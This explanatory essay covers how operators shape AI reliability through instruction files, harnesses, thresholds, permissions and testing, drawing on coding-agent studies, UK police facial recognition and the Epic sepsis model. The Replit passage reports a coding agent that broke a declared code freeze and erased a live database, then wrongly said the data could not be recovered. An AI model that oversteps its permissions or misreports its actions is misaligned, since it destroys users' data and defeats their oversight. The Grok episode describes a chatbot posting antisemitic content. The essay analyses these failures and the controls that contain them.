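Coding is a convenient area for testing written instructions, because a program's tests show whether a repair works. More than 60,000 open-source repositories contain a context file, which holds instructions for coding agents, and companies that sell these agents recommend using one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without a context file.

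The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of bug reports from popular Python projects. Those projects have no context files, so each agent generated one with its recommended command. Another 138 tasks came from CtxBench, which the researchers built from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added their own context files. Each agent tried each task once, and a task counted as solved only if all the tests passed.

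| Tasks solved (%) | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CtxBench, no file | CtxBench, generated file | CtxBench, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

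Compared with no file, generated files lowered the average score by half a point on one benchmark and two points on the other, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points. If the two kinds were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 26 tries. Having a stronger model write the file didn't reliably help.

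The costs are clearer. Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench. Gloaguen and colleagues report an increase of "at most 19%" for the developers' files, but they seem to have meant the average, because their cost table shows GPT-5.2's cost rising from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, an increase of 42%.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a smaller experiment on newer agents. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex (with GPT-5.5) attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs. The agent had no context file in the first condition, the whole file throughout in the second, and a short hint that it could consult a set of reference pages in the third. For two of the repositories, these pages were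 10 and 18 times as long as the context file.

Claude solved 53.3% with no file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with the reference pages. Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, respectively. Neither set of differences is distinguishable from noise.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that finding a ten-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. This is partly because most tasks were either so easy that the agent always succeeded or so hard that it never did, which left nothing for an instruction file to change. The useful tasks are those an agent solves some of the time, and these differed between the two agents. Six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for one agent but not the other.

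The larger study is therefore the better evidence. Its results make a large general benefit from context files unlikely, at least for Python projects, but it could have missed a gain of a few points.

### Obeyed without effect

The agents followed the instructions in the context files, which accounts for the extra cost. When a file mentioned *uv*, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average; when the file didn't mention it, they used it fewer than 0.01 times. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. With a file present, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. On CtxBench, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (units of text that it writes while working through a problem) when it had the developers' file.

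The context files led to few extra solutions, apparently because most of what they contained was already available to the agent or not what it needed. For example, most of the generated files had an overview of the code, but agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more, wasting steps on finding and reading the context file, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already included the text in its context.

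To test whether the context files were redundant, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the repositories. The generated files then raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This may be why some programmers are convinced that context files help, since many small projects have hardly any documentation.

Khatri examined failed runs that had come close to passing. In one task, the correct solution renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug. Khatri attributes such failures to poor implementation rather than missing knowledge. In a follow-up of 36 runs on two of these tasks, the context file never turned a failure into a pass.

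That diagnosis fits the bug better than the login token, because one sentence ("renew tokens before they expire") might have fixed the token problem. But no general file about the repository would contain that sentence. It belongs in the task description, and Khatri leaves open whether such specific instructions would help.

A side experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues suggests that clearer task descriptions can help a lot. To check the quality of CtxBench, they had a language model rewrite the SWE-bench bug reports in a standard form, with steps to reproduce the fault and a precise statement of the expected behaviour. Without a context file, GPT-5.2 solved 57.0% of the tasks from the original reports and 70.8% from the rewritten ones. Qwen3-30B-Coder went from 30.3% to 46.9%. The models and tests were the same, so the clearer descriptions removed nearly a third of GPT-5.2's failures.

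The model doing the rewriting had seen the correct solution. The researchers told it not to leak the answer, and they found no leaks when they inspected the CtxBench descriptions, which were written in the same way. Some of the gain may still come from hints that no real operator could give. Even so, the gain is much larger than either study found for context files. It also helps to explain why context files had no effect on CtxBench, where every task already came with a similarly detailed description and a file had less to add.

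### What context files are still good for

The tests in these studies check little beyond whether the code works. Suppose a team requires *uv* because its release process depends on it, and an agent fixes a bug with a different tool. The studies would score that run as a success, but it is a failure for the team and under Pan and colleagues' definition of reliability, which counts unacceptable processes as failures. The finding that agents follow such instructions almost exactly is therefore good news for the operator, even though following them does not raise the success rate.

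Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write instruction files themselves, include only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the repository, and measure the files' effect before adopting them. In support of shorter files, they found that removing the section on testing from the generated files reduced GPT-5.2's cost per task on CtxBench from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in the success rate.

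A fact that takes a long time to discover may be worth including even if it doesn't affect correctness. One of Khatri's repositories has a context file warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times when the same text was on a separate page it could consult. Average working time fell from 2,689 seconds to a little over 2,000. These figures come from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, so it is tentative. But the explanation is plausible, because without a warning, an agent has to run the tests before their running time becomes apparent.

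### Instructions that do damage

An instruction can also make a system worse even when it is clear and the system follows it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. The company blamed an update that had brought discarded instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours.

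xAI says that its engineers found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and observing what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines on his blog. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". None of them mentions Hitler or Jews. But when the post is an extremist one, a chatbot that matches its tone and doesn't mind giving offence will tend to produce more extremism. Someone reading the lines one at a time, with ordinary posts in mind, could easily have passed all three.

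The company's statement, printed in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), calls the cause of the posts "independent of the underlying language model". That is true in that nobody had to retrain the model to fix the problem. It goes too far if it means that the model played no part, since another model given the same instructions might have produced posts that were rude but not antisemitic.

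Ablation is a good method for this question, but the published account does not include how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. A company in xAI's position would also naturally prefer a cause that it can delete. There is little outside evidence. Fortune (2025) quotes Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, as saying that xAI changed Grok's system prompt on the Monday, the day before the posts, but he was explaining a shift to the political right that users had noticed, not discussing the lines that xAI later named.

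It was also the second such episode in two months. In May, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a model it considered too wordy, and added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had found no harm, and the company shipped the change on April 16. Users were by then complaining about the quality of Claude Code, so Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set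 of evaluations. On one of them, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company withdrew it on April 20.

So there is a measured effect, from a comparison with the model held fixed, and it is small. It also comes from one evaluation in a set of unstated size. With enough evaluations, one of them will show a 3% drop by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, although the matching drop in two models makes an accident less likely. What makes the case instructive is how harmless the instruction looks. A request to be brief sounds like a matter of style, but the text between an agent's tool calls is also part of the document that it works from, and a limit on words may be a limit on reasoning. (That explanation is a guess; Anthropic does not give one.)

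### The software around the words

The word limit was the last of three changes behind the complaints, and the only one that was an instruction. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Users could raise it again, but most kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it shipped an update that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the harness clear it again on every later turn. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

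InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit of the same incident, in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code before changing it to editing straight away. This fits Anthropic's account, but session records can't separate the effects of three overlapping changes. Customers who were unaffected provide a clearer comparison. Anthropic says that the faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, through which other companies connect Claude models to their own software. Operators who ran the same models in their own harness therefore did not get the forgetful version.

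A harness can also bring out more of a model's ability. Earlier research on coding agents, which Khatri cites, found that the order of the tools, the limits on how much text the model sees and the rules for retrying after a failure all affect performance, whatever the model. Gloaguen and colleagues add that developers now train their models to use the tools in their own harnesses, which can make the models substantially better at coding there than in a simpler harness.

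A model may therefore perform worse in an operator's home-made harness than in the developer's own product, though an operator using its own harness in the spring of 2026 would have avoided Anthropic's bug. Neither paper measures the difference, so an airline choosing between two harnesses would have to test both on the same refund requests.

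## Thresholds, permissions and limits on use

An instruction in a prompt makes the model more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee it. If the airline writes "never refund more than $200 without a supervisor" in the prompt, the assistant will usually comply, but a long conversation or a persuasive customer may still lead it to attempt a larger refund. The airline can also set its payment system to reject any refund above $200 that lacks a supervisor's code. That limit holds even if the model ignores or misunderstands the instruction, because the payment system enforces it.

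Operators can choose the threshold for an alert, which records a system may read or change, which actions need approval, how many steps an agent may take alone and which cases the system receives. These settings affect which errors take effect, how much damage one error can do and how many good results the operator gives up to limit errors. They mostly leave the model's base error rate unchanged.

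A hard limit also applies only as written. An assistant with a $200 cap per payment could pay a $600 refund in three parts, unless the payment system adds up the payments for each booking.

### What a threshold trades

As an illustration, suppose a police camera scans 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to people on a watchlist. The software scores how closely each face resembles a watchlist photograph. At a low threshold, it detects 90% of the listed people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. At a higher threshold, it detects 70% and raises a false alarm for 0.01%.

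| Illustrative setting | Listed people found | Listed people missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 9 | 1 | about 100 | 8% |
| Higher threshold | 7 | 3 | about 10 | 41% |

With the higher threshold, about 90 fewer people trigger a false alert, but two more listed people walk past undetected. The operator has to judge whether that is a good trade, because the model can't. The answer depends on what the two have done and on what officers do to the 90. A glance at a photograph is a small imposition compared with half an hour's detention.

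At the lower threshold, 92% of the alerts are wrong, about the same share as in the South Wales figures that Dietterich discusses. The matcher raises no alert for 99.9% of the people who are not on the list, but listed people are so rare that most alerts are still wrong. If 1,000 of the 100,000 faces belonged to listed people, the same threshold would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones. A police force can therefore raise the share of correct alerts without changing the threshold, by putting the camera where listed people are more common.

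An operator can also set more than one threshold, so that only the most serious warnings interrupt anyone. An AI assistant used in Kenyan clinics does this with colour-coded alert levels.

British law leaves the choice of facial recognition threshold to the police. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* quotes College of Policing guidance that forces should set the threshold "with care" and keep false alerts to an "acceptable level", which leaves open what level is acceptable. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Home Office has adopted a recommended threshold of 0.64, while a parliamentary briefing says some live systems use 0.6.

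### Britain's police database

The best-documented dispute over a threshold concerns a different use of the technology. After a crime, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and software searches for similar faces among the Police National Database's roughly 19 million photographs of people the police have detained. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

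The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, on photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police images. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In 3,914 other searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so every candidate above the threshold was a false match.

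The table shows how often a search found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned at least one false candidate when the person wasn't in it.

| Threshold | Found, Asian (%) | Found, Black (%) | Found, White (%) | False match, Asian (%) | False match, Black (%) | False match, White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
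| 0.80 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.70 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 |

At 0.90, no search returned a false match, but the software missed 13.1% of the Black volunteers and only 2.1% of the Asian ones. At 0.80, it found almost everyone, but false match rates differed between groups. The setting in between, 0.85, looks attractive because the software found 97.4% of people overall and returned false matches in only 0.2% of searches, with no statistically significant differences in false matches between groups.

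False match rates also differ by sex. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match 9.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. The ratio between the two groups of women is close to 100, but it is imprecise because so few White women had false matches. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but both groups are worse off, with false matches in 71.6% of searches for Black women and 14.9% of searches for White women.

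A false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the submitted picture, so the harm depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 34% of searches for people who are not in the database return a candidate, and Black women make up 37% of the top-ranked candidates. If the searches follow the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, those figures fall to 13% and 9%. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

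### A threshold raised and lowered again

The police had known about the problem for more than a year when these results came out. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that an earlier review by the laboratory had alerted police chiefs to it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision. A later official inspection, described in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, found that the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and reversed it later that month.

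The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches pointed to the right person. The change may mainly have spared the forces wasted work, if most of those matches were false, or it may have left identifiable suspects unidentified, if many were true. The inspection reports that both false and successful matches fell, but not in what proportions.

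The laboratory's figures can't settle them either. In its test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of the true matches, but its photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. A blurred image from a security camera tends to get a lower score even against the right person, so a high threshold would discard more true matches in real use. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. To choose a threshold sensibly, the council needed to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were correct. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to tell how well they were using the system.

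The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is now in use. However, the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's test, that rate was 97.4% overall at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the Home Office is referring to the same test, the police's threshold is probably no higher than about 0.80, where false matches differ substantially between groups.

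The official defence is that a trained user and an investigator must examine each candidate and look for other evidence before acting. The software does not enforce this rule. A match does not meet the legal standard for identifying someone, but about a third of the officers surveyed thought it did or were unsure. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any.

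The pressures on the threshold were also uneven. Investigators notice at once when their searches stop returning names, and can complain to the council. Someone who was briefly a suspect because of a false match may never learn why. Even the data-protection regulator, the ICO, had not heard about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

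An operator setting a threshold can only choose among the combinations of errors that the model makes possible, and a better model makes better combinations possible. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says police can use it at settings that show no significant differences between groups. It could also have updated the old one. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 while the police were still using 5.5, and that the company says its upgrades greatly reduced bias. The laboratory's report covers only 5.5, so it can't confirm the company's claim. In this case the developer's work limits what the operator can achieve, but the operator decides how long to keep the old version.

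### The Replit database

For an agent, an unnecessary permission is the equivalent of a badly placed threshold. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his approval.

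The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, it replied that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action without any record of why it occurred. The agent also said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function.

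The deletion was possible because the agent could reach the live database during development and had permission to delete its contents. The "freeze" existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in the software blocked the command. That instruction was clear, so better wording would probably not have been the most useful fix.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced several changes. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on the program would no longer touch customers' data. It also started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Masad noted that users could restore backups with one click, and promised to make the agent consult Replit's documentation.

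The separation is the strongest of these measures because an agent that made the same mistake would destroy only a test copy. A planning mode is just as firm if the harness withholds the editing tools, but much weaker if it only adds "do not edit" to the prompt. Backups make an error reversible but don't prevent it, and better documentation only makes it less likely.

The account comes from posts by Lemkin, a Replit customer, and the company's reply. Like other incident reports, it gives no failure rate, but it shows that an agent can break an emphatic and repeated instruction when its permissions allow it. The word "operator" is also hard to apply here, because Lemkin gave the instructions but Replit built the harness and decided what the agent could reach. Lemkin had no switch that would enforce a freeze. Amazon likewise blamed access rights, rather than its Kiro coding agent, for an outage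 involving the agent.

### How teams limit their agents

Many teams seem to have learned the same lesson before any disaster. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. The main results cover 86 agents from the survey that were in full use or on trial, though not everyone answered every question.

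Of the 60 agents with data on autonomy, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Interviewees said they limited the steps because the problems were hard, the agents' plans were unpredictable and extra steps caused delay. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't skip or add tasks. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed structure. That agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where mistakes do no outside harm, and automated tests checked its output before anything left the sandbox.

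Teams also restricted what their agents could touch:

- One agent that investigates faults in running software can read the system's data and write a report, but an engineer has to make the repair.
- Some agents can write changes in a sandbox, and fixed rules check the changes before they reach the live system.
- One team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee who is using it, so nobody can use the agent to see files that they couldn't open themselves.
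- Agents that serve outside customers often search only chosen document stores and need a person's approval at critical steps.

An airline could combine several of these controls. Its assistant might read bookings and fare rules, prepare a refund, and then wait for a supervisor to approve it. The approval screen should show the amount and the receiving account, both taken from the payment system. If it shows only the assistant's summary, the supervisor may approve a different refund from the one the assistant is about to issue.

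Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that practitioners achieve reliability through the design of the whole system and not through advances in the models. Their study is good evidence of what practitioners believe and do, but it does not establish that system design causes the reliability. It did not measure error rates under tight and loose limits, and it deliberately recruited teams whose agents had reached users, so teams that set equally tight limits and failed would mostly be missing. The participants also came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and they described their systems themselves. The researchers say that direct audits are under way.

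There is nothing special about ten steps, because the value of stopping for a person to check depends on how many faults that person finds. The interviews took place from April to November 2025, and the models that teams named were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Teams with newer models may reasonably allow longer runs, but the survey doesn't show how much longer.

### What tight limits cost

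Limits make it easy to achieve a low error rate. A facial-recognition system with a threshold that no face can meet never produces a false match. An assistant that passes every customer to a clerk never makes a wrong refund. Under the definition of reliability used by Pan, Hong and Xie, passing on a case that the system can't handle counts as a success. An operator who reports an error rate therefore also needs to report how many cases the system handled and what it missed.

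Two-thirds of the surveyed agents with a reported speed requirement could take minutes or longer to respond, so a pause for approval did little harm. However, five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Some of these teams had agents that talk to people by voice, and callers won't wait for a supervisor to review each sentence. Other teams reported that connecting an agent to older software, with its existing security and compliance rules, had forced them to drop functions or narrow the agent's job. The study does not measure how much work was lost as a result.

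In the airline example, limiting which cases the assistant handles can reduce errors. The old assistant got 500 of 10,000 requests wrong. Suppose 300 of those errors were in 1,000 unusual requests, such as bereavement fares and bookings with several airlines. If the airline stops the assistant from handling these and gives them to clerks, who get 4% wrong when they work alone, the clerks make 40 errors and the assistant makes 200 on the remaining 9,000. The total of 240 is lower than the 295 errors left when attentive clerks read all 10,000 decisions, and the clerks have only a tenth as many cases.

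This works only if the airline can recognise the unusual requests in advance and clerks handle them well. If the clerks got 10% of them wrong, the total would be 300 and the advantage would be gone.

Encouraged by the result, the airline might tighten the limit and send the clerks another 1,000 requests, this time routine ones. The clerks get 40 of these wrong, while the assistant would have got about 22 wrong. The tighter limit therefore adds about 18 errors as well as the cost of the clerks' time, and it would add more errors if the assistant were better. To decide where to set the limit, the airline can run the assistant in shadow mode on the requests withheld from it and compare its decisions with the clerks'.

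## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Shadow mode is useful for more than setting a limit. Careful operators include it as one stage in introducing any AI system.

The airline starts by writing down what counts as a failure, including less obvious ones such as needlessly passing a simple request to a clerk. The airline then runs the assistant on its own past requests, for which it already knows the right decisions. Shadow mode comes next, and someone looks into the live requests on which the assistant and the clerks disagree. (Sometimes the clerk turns out to be wrong.)

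Shadow mode can't harm customers, but it doesn't show how they will argue with the assistant or how clerks will behave once they see its advice. To find out, the airline lets the assistant decide perhaps 2% of requests for real. Engineers call this small group a canary. If errors stay low, the airline widens the release to 10% of requests, then half, then all of them. Staff keep checking a sample of decisions throughout. The airline also keeps the old arrangement ready in case it needs to switch back, which engineers call a rollback. A rollback is quick only if someone has the authority to order it and has decided in advance how bad the figures must get before doing so.

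In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for this kind of testing, called TEVV-Athlon. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, an organisation states its objectives, builds evaluations for its own context, takes measurements and then questions the evidence.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant decides 300 test requests without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that gets 1% of requests wrong would therefore still pass this 300-request test about one time in 20.

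When a test produces no errors, statisticians usually report a 95% upper bound, which is the error rate at which an error-free test would have only a 5% chance. For *n* trials and an error rate *p*, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 error-free trials the bound is 1%, which would mean 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests. One error in those 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The airline needs 3,000 error-free trials to lower it to 0.1%.

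Even this modest guarantee depends on how the airline chose its trials. If only 30 of the 300 requests concern bereavement fares, the bound for those requests is about 10%. If the 300 are rewordings of ten basic requests, the test provides little more evidence than ten trials would. And if the airline rewrites the prompt after every failure and reruns the same 300 requests until they all pass, it learns only that the prompt works on those 300, and it needs new requests to find out how the prompt handles others.

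The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Testing more cases doesn't help if they come from the wrong place or the tester marks them by the wrong standard, as many American hospitals discovered with an alarm for sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, but early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

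In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. Fierce Healthcare reports that at the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. MedCity News (2021) reports that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients but identified just 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

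In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but that the two sides disagree about what sepsis is and when it begins. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to help a hospital or its patients.

The timing may have mattered even more. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites a reported accuracy of 87% that fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. It fell to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors request when they suspect an infection. The model apparently relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried. An alarm that sounds after the doctor has ordered the test can score well without being useful,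 and a hospital that used Epic's definition of success would have seen only the good score.

Other hospitals ran their own checks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across these checks, so the model did worse than chance in at least one of them. In 2022 Epic released a second version, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients.

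Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the second version through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the threshold for each one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
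| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

The second version of the model beat the first at all four sites, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. But the right threshold varied widely from site to site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

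The bottom row also matters. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. If they were counted as misses, Michigan's alarm would catch about 42% of all its sepsis cases, not 60%. The results also depend on what counts as a correct alert. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and when the researchers checked each score above the threshold, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of them.

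After the switch, the hospitals kept the old model running silently, which made the comparison possible. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A system is much easier to test before staff rely on it. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

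All this is strong evidence that a hospital can't assume a vendor's figures apply to it, but weaker evidence about how testing affects errors. The four systems seem to have got different results mainly because they had different patients, and the researchers did not measure whether patients fared better.

### How many hospitals test

Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them locally. Healthcare Dive describes a study published in January 2025 in which 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it locally for bias.

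In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to the US health department's office for health technology (ASTP, 2025). Most of them said they evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, but fewer said they did so for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested only one of its ten models can therefore be counted as testing them. The answers were also self-reported, and nobody checked the quality of the tests.

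Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where the study's lead author works, contrasts these hospitals with rural ones that have fewer resources. Any difference in AI errors between hospitals that test and those that don't could therefore come from money or from models made for their own patients, rather than from testing.

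### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls come closer to measuring outcomes. Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The maker need not test it on patients first. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices against the official recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of these recalls happened within a year of clearance.

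Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Lee and colleagues had adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. (A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.)

However, in the same analysis, devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more devices, so more people can find a fault. Public companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units. A recall happens only when someone notices a fault and the company acts on it, so a faulty device that few people use may never be recalled.

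Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied much the same question with a different method and got a less clear answer. Of 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures is several times larger than the gap between them.

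For devices whose documents didn't say whether a study existed, the adjusted risk of recall was 1.39 times as high (interval 0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues call this an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. By the usual 95% standard, the data are compatible with no effect.

The adjustment may also go too far, because the characteristics it accounts for include reports of problems after launch. If skipping a clinical study leads to problems, and those problems lead to recalls, comparing only devices with similar problem reports hides part of the effect of skipping the study. The true ratio could lie between the raw and adjusted figures or outside that range.

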